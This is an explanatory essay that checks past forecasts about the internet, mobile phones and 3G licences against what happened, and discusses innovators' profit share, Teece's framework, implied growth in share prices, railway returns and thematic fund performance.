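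In 1993, Michael Botein wrote in *The New York Times* that national fibre networks were likely within 20 years, but that building them immediately would be premature because there was no strong demand. He advised cheap upgrades to existing lines until the technology improved. He was closer to the truth than WorldCom about what to build and when, although Book and Frontani quote him among those who doubted the internet.

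### The predicted losers

Many people expected the internet to eliminate middlemen, the firms that stand between producers and buyers. In August 1995 the lawyer Peter Huber told a conference that computer networks would let producers and consumers deal with each other directly. A month earlier, the technology writer and investor Esther Dyson had predicted in *Wired* that much of the money would go to middlemen who could add something, for example by selecting, filtering or guaranteeing what they sold. Book and Frontani found no other early forecaster who predicted that buyers would prefer to use a middleman.

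| Predicted loser | Did it lose? | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Yes | From the late 1990s | Airlines cut commissions, and travellers booked online |
| Newspapers | Yes | Mostly after 2005 | Advertisers left, above all classified advertisers |
| Bookshops | Independents first, then chains | 1990s, then around 2010 | Large chain shops, then Amazon |
| Car dealers | Mostly no | – | State laws protected them |
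| Banks | Mostly no | Branches declined after 2009 | They put their own services online |

American travel agents fell from about 124,000 in 2000 to about 74,000 in 2014. Part of the cause came before online booking. Airlines had traditionally paid agents 10% of the ticket price, but in February 1995, the year before Microsoft opened its Expedia booking site, Delta capped this at $50 for a domestic return trip, and other airlines copied it. The large airlines ended standard commissions in 2002, when many passengers could buy tickets from them online. Huber's mechanism was therefore real but incomplete, and new middlemen such as Expedia and Booking.com took over much of the trade.

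Forecasters were right that newspapers would lose but generally wrong about why. The novelist Michael Crichton expected software to assemble a personal front page for each reader, and asked how a newspaper could compete. None of the four entries that Book and Frontani list under the newspaper industry mentions classified advertisements, the short paid notices for jobs, cars and homes. American papers earned $19.6 billion from these in 2000 and $4.6 billion in 2012, a drop that accounts for about half of the fall in their print advertising revenue over those years. Free listings on Craigslist, and specialist sites for jobs and cars, did more damage at first than personalised news did.

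Newspaper owners had anticipated part of this. Meeker and DePuy describe CareerPath, a jobs site that six large papers were building together. The papers also had time to adapt, since their advertising revenue did not peak until 2005. But a site with only job advertisements could charge less than a newspaper because it had no newsroom to pay for.

The forecast for bookshops came true at first, but the spread of huge chain shops explains the early losses among independent shops better than Amazon does. Membership figures from the American Booksellers Association show that their number fell by about 40% between 1995 and 2000. Amazon was still small for most of that time, with sales of $16 million in 1996. Amazon later hurt the chains, and Borders closed in 2011. The number of independents has grown since 2009, which almost nobody predicted.

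Car dealers and banks kept their place between producer and buyer. US state laws stop most carmakers from selling directly to the public. The number of new-car dealerships fell from about 22,000 in 2000 to about 17,000 in the early 2020s, but many of the closures came when General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009. A banker quoted in 1990 expected 10% of the population to bank from home by the middle of the decade, and said banks would no longer need nearby branches. Home banking took longer to catch on, and the number of American bank branches rose until 2009, when it reached nearly 100,000. Customers eventually moved online, mostly with the banks they already used.

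Dyson's forecast about middlemen in general was more accurate than Huber's. The internet removed many of the old ones, but firms that helped buyers search, compare and trust sellers became some of the largest companies in the world. The outcome for small shops was also mixed. Richard Sclove, who ran a research centre on public policy, predicted in 1994 that online shopping would "finish what Wal-Mart started", while others expected it to let small producers in Montana sell to the world. Many small shops closed, and many small sellers found distant customers, but those sellers now often pay Amazon or eBay to reach them.

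### Scoring the sceptics

The astronomer Clifford Stoll is the most quoted doubter of the period. In *Newsweek* on 27 February 1995, he wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and no computer network would change how government works. He was wrong about newspapers. Quartz also marks the other two claims wrong, but no CD-ROM replaced teachers, and the claim about government is too vague to score.

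Stoll also rightly doubted that shops would become obsolete. Americans still do about five-sixths of their retail spending offline. But he ridiculed the idea that people would buy airline tickets or book restaurants online, and both became ordinary. He was right that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, but he treated the problem as permanent when companies were already working on it. He later called the article "my 1995 howler". In the passage he was attacking promises about what the internet would replace, though Quartz says he had declared that the internet would fail.

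In June 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted in *Red Herring*, a business magazine, that the growth of the internet would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other, and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". The forecast is often quoted with the wrong source. His first claim was wrong, as the number of internet users rose from about 361 million in 2000 to nearly two billion in 2010. Krugman did not say how he would measure the economic effect, but few economists would defend the comparison with the fax machine.

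Bob Metcalfe, who had invented a standard way of linking office computers, made a more testable forecast. In a column in late 1995, he predicted that the internet would suffer a catastrophic collapse in 1996. It did not, and in 1997 he ate a printed copy of the column in front of an audience. Meeker and DePuy had thought a shortage of capacity was one of the most likely problems for the industry, but within five years the industry had too much capacity.

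The best-known sceptics doubted that people would use the internet, and they were mostly wrong. People who accepted that it would spread but doubted that its builders would profit did better, including Botein on fibre and Meeker and DePuy on internet access.

### Whether consumers received most of the benefit

In October 1999, five months before share prices peaked, Kay reported that Gates had forecast in a London talk that most of the benefits of the internet would go to consumers. Kay agreed, and thought railway companies had been better placed to defend their profits than the companies building the internet.

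The best later test comes from large online surveys in which the economists Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) had Americans choose between keeping something and being paid to give it up. In 2017 the median person wanted about $17,500 to go a year without all search engines, about $840 without online shopping and about $320 without social media. That year, Google's parent company took in less than $200 per American internet user from all its products, and Facebook took in about $84 per user in the United States and Canada.

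These figures support Gates, but they are rough. Most of the choices were hypothetical, and people who need a search engine for their job may name a sum that reflects their salary. The sums also cover whole categories of service, so they cannot show what any one company adds. The result is more modest for social media than for search, with users gaining perhaps four times what Facebook collected.

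Kay's reasoning fits the fibre companies well, since competition destroyed their margins, but it does not fit Google or Facebook. Advertisers go where the users are, and people join the social network their friends already use, so rivals struggled to take customers from either company. A few firms can still make enormous profits when consumers receive most of the benefit.

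## Checking which part of the industry earns the profit: forecasts about mobile phones

In 2000 European telephone companies correctly predicted that people would use the internet on their mobile phones, and by early 2001 they had agreed to pay governments more than €100 billion for licences to provide it. But most of the profit from smartphones went to Apple and Google, neither of which sold phones in 2000. One way to check a forecast like this is to divide the industry into parts and ask which part would have to earn the profit.

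| Part | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Licence winners would earn far more from data | Operators stayed in business but wrote off much of what they had paid |
| Handsets | Nokia, the largest maker, would stay strong | Apple earned most of the profit, and Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014 |
| Chips | Intel thought the iPhone would sell too few to be worth supplying | Qualcomm and others supplied chips based on designs from the British firm Arm |
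| Operating systems | Nokia's Symbian would lead, or later Microsoft's Windows Phone would come second | Google's Android and Apple's iOS took almost the whole market |
| Apps and content | Operators would sell these through their own portals | Independent developers sold them, and Apple and Google took a commission |

### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

Writers on forecasting often repeat a story that the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T around 1980 to expect 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in the United States by 2000. The FCC, the American communications regulator, reported 109.5 million at the end of 2000, about 120 times the forecast.

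The 900,000 figure is better documented than its source. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives the usual version. The So What? newsletter's *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* and a 1999 account in The Economist both say McKinsey was estimating the world market. Rutgers WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* describes the figure as a US projection that AT&T itself had filed with the FCC, and does not mention McKinsey. Consultants may have supplied AT&T's figures, but the original McKinsey report does not appear to be public. It is therefore safest to call the number an AT&T projection commonly attributed to McKinsey.

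The story also oversimplifies why AT&T left the business. Its engineers had given the FCC a full design for a cellular network in 1971. Engel, one of those engineers, recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that disputes over the airwaves then delayed commercial service by thirteen years. By that time the government was breaking up AT&T, which let its cellular licences go to the new regional telephone companies. Low expectations, which many in the industry shared, made this easier to justify. RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008) quotes a prediction that sounded boastful in early 1984, when Donald Porter, a telephone company's marketing director, said the country would have "over 2 million subscribers by the end of this century".

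Craig McCaw, who owned a small cable television company, found AT&T's projection in 1981 and drew the opposite conclusion from it. He began acquiring licences, which then cost about $4.50 for each resident of the area they covered, and used AT&T's own figures to persuade banks to lend against them. In 1989 he paid $350 a resident for a rival company. AT&T agreed in 1993 to buy McCaw's company for $11.5 billion. The forecast was 120 times too low, but McCaw could still make a fortune by relying on it because the licences were cheap and the FCC allowed only two networks in each area.

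Forecasters kept underestimating the number of customers. In 1993 analysts expected 25 million American subscribers by 1997, but there were more than 60 million by early 1999, according to Hill's *#TBT* (2020). Forecasters also overestimated revenue from data. In a 1994 book in Elon University's archive, Bill Eager wrote that American revenue from wireless data could approach $10 billion a year by 2000. It was $545 million in 2001, according to RCR Wireless' *Wireless revenues jump 22 percent in second half of 2001* (2002).

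### A forecast worth €100 billion

Third-generation (3G) networks were the first designed to give phones high-speed internet access. In April 2000 five companies paid the British government £22.5 billion for 3G licences. In August six companies paid Germany about €50 billion, and no later German auction has come close to that total, according to heise online's *The billion-dollar game* (2025). By February 2001 governments in western Europe had sold licences for about €105 billion, according to the ITU (2001), the United Nations telecommunications agency.

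By a rough calculation, the five British winners together had to earn £2.6 billion a year to recover the price of their licences, assuming that investors wanted 10% a year and the licences lasted 20 years. Each company also had to spend £1.5–3 billion on a network, according to *U.K. auction winners face unknown future* (2000), an article in RCR Wireless, which raises the total to £3.5–4.4 billion a year. Britain had about 35 million mobile phones in 2000, so the companies needed £100–126 a year from each phone after running costs. The average customer in western Europe then spent about £300 a year. Some of the £100–126 could have been profit that the operators were already making and would have lost without a licence, so the increase they needed was probably smaller.

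The operators did expect a large increase. In October 2002 the research firm Forrester reported on interviews with licence holders in *Europe's 3G Operators Won't See Break-Even Until 2014 At The Earliest*. The established operators among them expected 3G to bring in 5% of their revenue in its first year and 39% in its fifth. They also expected about half of European customers to be using it in 2007. Ron Sommer, the head of Deutsche Telekom, had said that his mobile business would make profits on 3G in Germany from its launch in 2003, according to Gregson (2001), in *Will German operators beat the spread?*

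The bids are imperfect evidence of what companies believed, because the prices also depended on the rules of each auction. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer, 2001) reports that similar licences sold for €650 a resident in Britain and €20 in Switzerland, where only four bidders competed for four licences. In Germany, seven companies competed for twelve blocks of airwaves. When one dropped out, at about 55% of the British price, the other six could have taken two blocks each. But the two largest kept bidding until the price reached 94% of the British level, then settled for two blocks each. *The German UMTS Design* (Ewerhart and Moldovanu, 2002) calculates that the companies paid almost €20 billion "for nothing".

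Some operators may also have bid out of fear. In 2000 the consultant Stephane Piot told The Independent that nobody had proved the business case for 3G, but that existing operators could not do without it. Klemperer and Ken Binmore, who led the team that advised the British government on its auction, disagree in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2001). They point out that new entrants set the prices and had nothing to lose by staying out. One winner resold part of its licence at a profit soon afterwards. Their argument is strong for Britain, where nine newcomers bid, so the British price is the best measure of what companies expected.

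### What the operators earned

Klemperer notes that by 2001 analysts valued licences at about €50 per resident, around a tenth of the previous year's estimates. That summer the Finnish operator Sonera gave its Norwegian licence back to the government for nothing.

The British operator mmO2 wrote £9.7 billion off the value of its assets in the year to March 2003, and The Irish Times (2003) attributed more than half of this to 3G licences. A year later mmO2 (2004) reported its first pre-tax profit, of £95 million. The new operator 3 lost £972 million in Britain in 2003, according to The Independent's *3's UK launch costs add up to close to £1bn*. Two of the six companies that won German 3G licences, Mobilcom and Quam, abandoned their plans after paying about €8.4 billion each.

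Vodafone, the largest operator in Europe, wrote off £23.5 billion in the year to March 2006, according to its *Final Results* (2006), and another £11.6 billion the year after. These sums were mainly goodwill, the premium that Vodafone had paid for other operators, though people sometimes count them as losses on 3G. Vodafone blamed part of the second write-off on higher interest rates, regulation and price competition in Germany, according to Accountancy Age's *Asset write-down scuppers Vodafone's profits*. Without the write-offs, Vodafone made a profit of £6.3 billion in the year to March 2006. Its shareholders had overpaid for a business that still made money, as Cisco's buyers did in 2000.

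Customers took up 3G much more slowly than the operators had expected. In mid-2006, 8.7 million of Vodafone's 94.1 million European customers, or about 9%, had 3G devices (Vodafone, 2006). Data other than text messages brought in £0.8 billion that year (Converge Digest, *Vodafone outlines strategic objectives*), less than 3% of revenue.

Forrester had been more cautious. Its 2002 forecast that only 10% of Europeans would use 3G in 2007 was too low, but it was closer than the operators' 50%. In January 2001 Forrester had predicted that the industry's operating profits would disappear in 2007, that only five groups would be left by 2008, and that none of the newcomers would survive after 2007. All three predictions were wrong. It also named BT Cellnet, later mmO2, as one of four certain survivors, but Spain's Telefónica bought it in 2006. Forrester was right to doubt the demand, but it assumed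 that weak demand would destroy the operators.

### Scoring the smartphone forecasts

After the iPhone went on sale in 2007, the research firms Gartner and IDC regularly forecast each operating system's share of smartphone sales. The table shows each forecast share in per cent, followed by the actual share.

| Forecast | Android | iPhone | Windows | Symbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2009, for 2012 | 14 → 66 | 14 → 19 | 13 → 3 | 39 → 4 |
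| Gartner, September 2010, for 2014 | 30 → 81 | 15 → 15 | 4 → 3 | 30 → under 1 |
| Gartner, April 2011, for 2015 | 49 → 82 | 17 → 16 | 20 → 2 | near 0 → near 0 |
| IDC, March 2011, for 2015 | 45 → 82 | 15 → 16 | 21 → 2 | near 0 → near 0 |
| IDC, June 2012, for 2016 | 53 → 85 | 19 → 14 | 19 → under 1 | near 0 → 0 |

Mackie (2011) gives Gartner's April 2011 figures in *Gartner: Windows Phone To Leapfrog Apple*. The actual shares for 2015 come from adding up Gartner's quarterly counts, the last of which are in Gartner (2016).

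The forecasters got the iPhone's share nearly right and underestimated Android every time. Gartner's April 2011 forecast was off by about 13 percentage points on average across five operating systems, including BlackBerry. Assuming that shares would stay at their 2010 levels would have given an average error of about 23 points, though it would have been more accurate for the iPhone and Windows. The firms also underestimated the whole market. Gartner expected sales of 1.1 billion smartphones in 2015 and IDC expected 982 million, but people bought about 1.42 billion. Apple therefore sold more phones than Gartner's figures implied, even though its share was slightly smaller than forecast.

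The error about Windows came from one piece of news. In September 2010 Gartner expected Microsoft to sell about 34 million phones in 2014, and the actual number was about 35 million. Then in February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian with Windows Phone, and Gartner raised its forecast of Microsoft's share about fivefold. According to Engadget's *Gartner: Android grabbing over 38 percent of smartphone market* (2011), Gartner reasoned that Nokia would sell large numbers of Windows phones through its worldwide sales channels. Gartner and IDC both assumed that Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia whatever software its phones ran.

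The journalist Weintraub (2011), in *IDC: Android global market share at 40%*, accepted IDC's forecast for that year but had no idea where its 2015 numbers came from, since the leading operating system had not existed three years earlier.

### Ballmer and Christensen on the iPhone

Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, told *USA Today* in April 2007 that there was "no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share". Lists of failed predictions, such as University of Notre Dame's *Spectacularly incorrect predictions made by smart(?) people*, usually quote only that remark. Ballmer went on to say that Apple might get 2 or 3% of all phones sold and might make a lot of money, but that he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60 to 80% of phones.

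By the middle of 2015 Apple sold about 10% of all mobile phones, three to five times the share Ballmer had forecast. He was right that Apple could make a lot of money from a small share. He was also right that one company could put its software in most of the world's phones, but that company was Google.

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that incumbents often lose to cheap, simple products that they see no reason to fight, but usually defeat newcomers who offer a better version of what they already sell. In June 2007 he told *BusinessWeek* that the iPhone was a better phone, and that by his theory "Apple won't succeed with the iPhone". He expected Nokia and others to fight back, and they did. Christensen later said he had compared the iPhone with the wrong product, because it was competing with the laptop. The theory's prediction depends on which incumbent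 the forecaster chooses, and someone who applied it to laptops in 2007 could have predicted that the iPhone would succeed.

### Why the profit went to Apple and Google

Five steps explain most of the outcome:

1. The operators all sold much the same service. Customers could switch to a cheaper network, and in the United States price wars among six operators halved subscription rates between 1999 and 2002, according to Rutgers WINLAB.
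2. Apple took control of what the phone could do. Operators had usually chosen which services appeared on the phones they sold. AT&T let Apple decide this in return for being the only American network with the iPhone. It then had to carry the traffic, and Elmer-DeWitt (2009), in *AT&T: What iPhone problem?*, describes the strain on its network.
3. Developers followed the users. Writing an app for a second system costs extra, so developers began with the systems that had the most paying customers. More apps then attracted more customers to those systems.
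4. Late systems could not catch up. Windows phones had few apps because they had few users, and people avoided them because they had few apps. In May 2015 Gartner (2015) blamed a "weak ecosystem" for the poor sales, meaning the apps and services around a phone.
5. Google gave Android to any manufacturer free of charge. This spread it quickly, but left the manufacturers selling phones with nearly the same software, so most of them competed on price. Gartner (2015) noted that newcomers could enter easily, and that some did not rely on profits from hardware at all.

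Anyone who wanted Apple's system had to buy an Apple phone, so Apple could charge more. The investment bank Canaccord Genuity estimated that Apple earned 92% of the operating profit of the eight largest smartphone makers in early 2015, when it sold 18% of the phones. Google earned its money from advertising and its app store. The economist David Teece has a more general theory of why owners of such scarce assets profit from other people's inventions.

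Chip makers also did well, because every phone needed a processor and a radio, and few firms could design them. Intel turned down the chance to supply the iPhone's processor. Paul Otellini, who ran Intel, said in 2013 that Apple had offered less than Intel expected the chip to cost, but that this estimate proved wrong and sales were a hundred times higher than anyone had thought.

An investor could have known about the third and fourth steps in 2000, since Microsoft had already benefited from the same process in personal computers. Knowing which company would benefit in phones was much harder. Even Apple did not plan for this process at first, and it sold the first iPhone without an app store.

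### Cameras, text messages, taxis and money

Smartphones also changed trades outside the telephone industry. Forecasters had noticed several of the technical features but usually failed to predict who would gain or lose.

| Effect | Outcome | Forecast in print? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera makers lose | Yearly shipments of digital cameras fell from about 120 million in 2010 to about 8 million in 2021 | Partly; Forrester listed cameras in 2002, as a feature that would delay 3G phones |
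| Makers of satellite navigation devices lose | Garmin's shares fell about 16% and TomTom's about 21% on the day in 2009 when Google announced free navigation | Investors reacted on the day |
| Operators lose income from text messages | British texts peaked around 2011–12, then fell by more than two-thirds in ten years | Yes; Forrester in 2001, but too early |
| Ride-hailing firms gain | Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010 | Only in part; forecasters expected operators to sell location services |
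| App stores gain | Apple's opened in July 2008 and took 30% of sales | Only in part; the Japanese operator DoCoMo had charged for outside content since 1999 |
| Mobile money spreads in Kenya | M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, opened in 2007 and reached most households | Not in this form; its designers first tested it for loan repayments |

In 2001 Forrester predicted that mobile operators' revenue from text messages would "rise then fall" by 2005 because new competitors would cut prices. Revenue did fall, but several years later, and because people moved to internet services such as WhatsApp. In the same report, Forrester listed content, retail, advertising and location data among the operators' new sources of income, and predicted that these would bring in only €106 per customer a year. All four became large businesses, but mostly for other companies, so Forrester was right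 to doubt that the operators would profit much from them.

Garmin's investors were right in 2009 about its car devices, whose sales shrank for years. But like the gas companies, Garmin kept its skills and found other customers. It sold more watches and more equipment for aircraft and boats, and its revenue rose from $3.5 billion in 2008 to $6.3 billion in 2024.

In Kenya the network operator did earn the profit. M-Pesa worked on the simplest phones, through a SIM card menu controlled by Safaricom, the largest operator. Safaricom also recruited the shopkeepers who exchanged cash for phone credit, and a rival could not easily do the same. M-Pesa now provides about two-fifths of Safaricom's service revenue. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had also lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2% of the total, out of poverty.

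## Checking who keeps the gain and what the share price assumes

Apple and Google kept much of the profit from smartphones, but most innovators keep very little of the value their innovations create. A forecaster therefore has to check how much of the gain a winner can keep, and an investor also has to check how much of that profit the share price already reflects.

### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to customers. He measured "Schumpeterian" profits, which a firm earns by innovating, on top of the ordinary return on its capital.

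His estimate combines two numbers. He inferred from economy-wide data on productivity and profits that an innovator at first keeps about 7% of what an innovation saves. He judged that this profit shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up, while the saving lasts because nobody forgets the cheaper method. If a new process saves £100 every year, the innovator keeps £7 in the first year, £5.60 in the second and £4.48 in the third, and customers get the rest.

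To add up gains from different years, economists discount the later ones. If *a* is the share of the gain the innovator keeps at first, *d* is the yearly rate at which that share shrinks, and *r* is the discount rate, then the innovator's share of the total gain is *a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*). With 7% for *a*, 20% for *d* and 9% for *r*, the formula gives 2.2%.

The result is sensitive to the second number, but it stays small as long as the first is right. If the profit shrank by 5% a year, innovators would keep 4.5% of the gain, and if it never shrank they would keep 7%. The first number is open to doubt because productivity also rises through things no firm created for profit, such as better schooling and public research. Counting those gains makes the total larger and the innovators' share smaller. Nordhaus also left out what founders and engineers took as pay. *Schumpeterian Profits and the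 Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and still found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gain.

The "alchemist" in the title learns to turn lead into gold and values the discovery at today's gold price, although the discovery would soon make gold about as cheap as lead. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the 2004 paper, investors in the late 1990s may have made this mistake by overestimating how much of the gain internet companies would keep.

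An average of 2% is a poor guide to any one company. Google collected roughly 1% of the value of search and Facebook about a quarter of the value of social media, based on what Americans said in 2017 they would need to be paid to give up each service. Google still became one of the most valuable companies in the world, because the gain was enormous and nearly all of that 1% went to one company. British railway owners received perhaps a quarter to a third of the total gain, but nearly all of that was an ordinary return on the money they had spent, so they kept almost nothing by Nordhaus's definition.

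### Inventors, imitators and owners of complements

Nordhaus's average does not explain why some firms keep more than others. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, offered an explanation for why customers, imitators and other firms often gain more than the inventor. It has three parts, which a reader can also find in *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, and a forecaster can turn them into three questions:

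1. How easily can rivals copy the invention? Patents and secrecy both help, but patents often protect less in practice than in theory.
2. Has the industry settled on a standard design? Until it has, the inventor may commit to a version that buyers reject, and a later firm can take the basic idea and improve it.
3. What else does the product need, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair service, and who owns it?

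The first and third questions give four simplified cases.

| | The other things needed are easy to get | The other things needed are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to copy** | The inventor profits | The inventor and the owner of the scarce asset divide the profit |
| **Easy to copy** | Customers get most of the gain | The owner of the scarce asset profits |

Internet access in the 1990s belongs in the bottom left, since thousands of firms could rent lines and sign up customers. Human insulin belongs in the top right. The biotechnology firm Genentech made it with modified bacteria in 1978 but licensed it to Eli Lilly, which already sold insulin and had the factories and salespeople.

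The CT scanner, which combines X-rays from many angles into a picture of a slice through the body, was a commercial failure for the company that invented it. Godfrey Hounsfield, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, designed it at EMI, a British company better known for its records. Doctors in London first scanned a patient with it in 1971, and EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973. Its patents did not keep rivals out, and American hospitals also needed training, repairs and a supplier they trusted. General Electric already sold them X-ray machines and had engineers nearby. EMI lost its lead within about six years and left the business within about eight. Weakened by losses on scanners, it agreed to a takeover in 1979.

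For a time, the artificial sweetener aspartame was a clear success for its inventor, the American drug company Searle. Searle sold it as NutraSweet, and its patent kept rivals out of the United States until the end of 1992. Until then, soft-drink makers there had to buy aspartame from Searle or from Monsanto, which bought Searle in 1985. As the patent ran out, a new producer, Holland Sweetener, was ready to supply them, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi used its offer to get cheaper long-term contracts from Monsanto. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff estimated in *Harvard Business Review* in 1995 that the two companies saved a combined $200 million a year.

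Both cases fit Nordhaus's picture of fading profits, although aspartame's fell suddenly when the patent ended and not by a steady 20% a year. They also fit Teece's account, but EMI isn't a fair test of it because he used EMI as an example. He used Searle too, but its patent ended six years after he wrote, and his reasoning would have pointed to what happened next. Once anyone could make the sweetener, the scarce assets were the drink brands, and their owners gained.

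The theory is harder to use in advance, because a forecaster has to know which asset will be scarce. The telephone companies that bought 3G licences in 2000 could have argued that airwaves were the scarce asset that the mobile internet needed. Governments limited the number of licences, but four to six companies in each country held them and sold much the same service. A forecaster should therefore also check how many companies own the scarce asset and how easily customers can switch between them.

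### Working backwards from the price

A correct forecast of a company's profits earns only an ordinary return if it is already priced in. To earn more, an investor needs the company to do better than the price implied. A rough calculation shows what that requires:

1. Divide the company's market value by its yearly profit.
2. Choose the yearly return you want and the number of years you will hold the shares.
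3. Guess how many times its profit the company will be worth at the end, when it is larger and growing more slowly.
4. Work out how fast profit must grow to make these fit together, and compare that with how fast companies of this size have usually grown.

At its peak in March 2000 Cisco was worth about $555 billion, or roughly 200 times its profit for that financial year. Suppose a buyer wanted 10% a year for ten years and expected the shares to sell for 20 times profit at the end. The company's value had to rise 2.6-fold while the multiple fell from 200 to 20, so profit had to rise 26-fold, or about 38% a year. Over those ten years Cisco's yearly profit rose slightly less than threefold, from $2.7 billion to $7.8 billion. Even without foreseeing the crash, the buyer could have noticed that 38% a year for a decade was an extreme forecast for a company that was already so large.

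The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Warren Buffett, in talks he and Loomis wrote up in 1999, pointed out that American output grew by 370% between the end of 1964 and the end of 1981, while the Dow Jones index of large companies moved from 874 to 875. His main explanation was that the yield on long-term government bonds rose from just over 4% to more than 15%. When safe bonds pay more, investors pay less for the same future profits.

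During the internet boom, a July 1999 survey found that Americans who had been investing for less than five years expected returns of 22.6% a year over the next decade. Buffett argued against this optimism, saying that investors as a group can't take more out of companies than the companies earn. The 500 largest American companies had earned $334 billion in 1998, and in March 1999 they were worth $9.9 trillion, about 30 times as much. He assumed that the economy would grow by 5% a year including inflation, that profits would remain roughly the same share of it and that interest rates would not change. After dividends and the costs of trading and advice, he expected shares to return about 6% a year for the next 17 years.

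Loomis (2016), in *Warren Buffett turns out to be more prescient about stocks than politics*, checked the forecast when its term ended and judged that Buffett had been right. The Dow rose from 11,194 at his first talk to its first close above 19,000 on 22 November 2016, a gain of about 3% a year. Dividends added more than two percentage points a year.

Few forecasts in this field have had such a clear number and date, but Buffett was right partly because errors cancelled out, as they did for the railway between Edinburgh and Glasgow. Interest rates fell by more than half, and profits rose well above 6% of national output, a level he thought only a wild optimist would expect to last. Both changes helped shareholders, who still earned roughly what he had predicted because they had paid so much for their shares in 1999.

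In the same talks, Buffett counted failed car and aircraft makers. He concluded that an investor should judge a company's advantage over its rivals, and above all how long it will last, rather than how much its industry will change society. Even he found this hard to apply to airlines, which by his count had made no money overall by 1992. His company began buying shares in the four largest US airlines in 2016, after mergers had reduced competition, and sold them at a loss in 2020 when the pandemic cut air travel.

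### Railway shares against newer industries

If investors usually pay too much for new industries and too little for old ones, shares in declining industries should sometimes do well. In a yearbook for Credit Suisse (2015), Dimson, Marsh and Staunton tested this with American transport shares. They calculated what $1 invested at the start of 1900 was worth by the end of 2014, with dividends reinvested. Railways made up 63% of the market's value in 1900. The comparison adds the two newer industries later, each starting at the value the railway investment had reached by then.

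| American shares | Enter in | Value at the end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1900 | $62,716 |
| Whole market | 1900 | $39,134 |
| Road transport | 1926 | $10,570 |
| Airlines | 1934 | $7,090 |

On these figures, railways returned about 10.1% a year and the market 9.6%. Railways beat road transport by about two percentage points a year and airlines by nearly three. The road figures cover firms such as bus and truck operators, so they do not test Buffett's point about car makers.

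Someone who forecast in 1950 that trucks and aircraft would take the railways' business was right, and railway shares trailed far behind the market until the early 1970s. By then, trucks on the new interstate highways had taken much of the railways' freight, airlines had taken almost all their long-distance passengers, and Penn Central had failed in 1970 in the largest American bankruptcy until then. After that, railway shares outperformed airline shares, road transport shares and the market, although railways never regained their old place in the economy. Deregulation and higher productivity helped, and the economist Jeremy Siegel argues that the shares had become too cheap after the bankruptcies.

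Railways are not typical of declining industries. Of the 15 American industries that Dimson, Marsh and Staunton could follow from 1900 to 2014, ten did worse than the market, including coal, steel, textiles and shipbuilding. Tobacco did best, turning $1 into $6.3 million. In Britain, canal shares lost more than 70% of their value in the 25 years after the first public steam railway opened in 1825, even though canals kept much of their freight for most of that time.

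The evidence against new companies is more consistent than the evidence for old industries. Credit Suisse cites a study by the economist Jay Ritter of 7,793 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2012. People who bought at the offer price gained an average of 17.9% on the first day. Over the next three years, the shares did 18.6% worse than the market. In Britain, £1 invested in 1980 and kept in companies listed for three years or less grew to £20 by the end of 2014, while £1 kept in companies listed for more than twenty years grew to £61.

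### Funds that follow a theme

Thematic funds let anyone invest in a forecast of winners, so their results directly test the price claim. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,007 American exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that held American shares between 1993 and 2019. ETFs are baskets of shares that investors can buy and sell on a stock exchange like a single share. The paper classed 508 of the funds as broad and 499 as specialised. Of the specialised funds, 404 followed one sector or industry and 95 followed a theme that crossed industries, such as clean energy.

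In every calendar month, the researchers put all the one-month-old specialised funds into one portfolio, all the two-month-old funds into another, and so on up to sixty months, giving larger funds more weight. For each age, they compared returns with what a standard statistical model would predict for shares with the same exposure to four influences: the general market, company size, how cheap the shares were, and recent price rises. The difference is the risk-adjusted return, and adding up the sixty differences gives the result for a fund's first five years.

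Specialised funds lost about 6% a year on this measure in their first five years, or about 30% in total. In an earlier version of the research, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) estimated the loss at 5% a year, using a slightly different sample of 1,080 funds. In the published version, specialised funds of all ages lost 3.2% a year, while the result for broad funds was indistinguishable from zero.

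Even in a plain comparison with the market, without the model of the four influences, the average specialised fund trailed by 0.37% a month in its first five years, or more than 4% a year. But a quarter of the funds beat the market by at least 0.22% a month, so some people who chose a theme did well.

Fees can't explain a gap of this size, because the median specialised fund charged 0.57% a year and the median broad fund 0.35%. Ben-David and colleagues also rejected the idea that investors accepted low returns in exchange for insurance against some risk, because investors tended to withdraw their money after poor results. The evidence fits the simpler explanation that the funds bought shares that were already too expensive. Before a launch, the shares had risen fast and received favourable news coverage. Afterwards, coverage became less favourable and analysts cut their growth forecasts.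 A company can bring an ETF to market in as little as 75 days, soon enough to catch a theme while it is popular.

Most of the funds in this study followed ordinary sectors, so the 6% is a better guide to newly launched narrow funds in general than to thematic ones. In Morningstar's *Global Thematic Fund Landscape 2025*, Lamont (2025) counted a record 3,198 thematic funds worldwide in September 2025. Over longer periods, investors had less than a 10% chance of picking one that survived and beat global shares. In Europe, 68% of the thematic funds that existed in mid-2009 had closed by mid-2024, and 5% had survived and beaten the global index, according to the trade publication Investment Officer.

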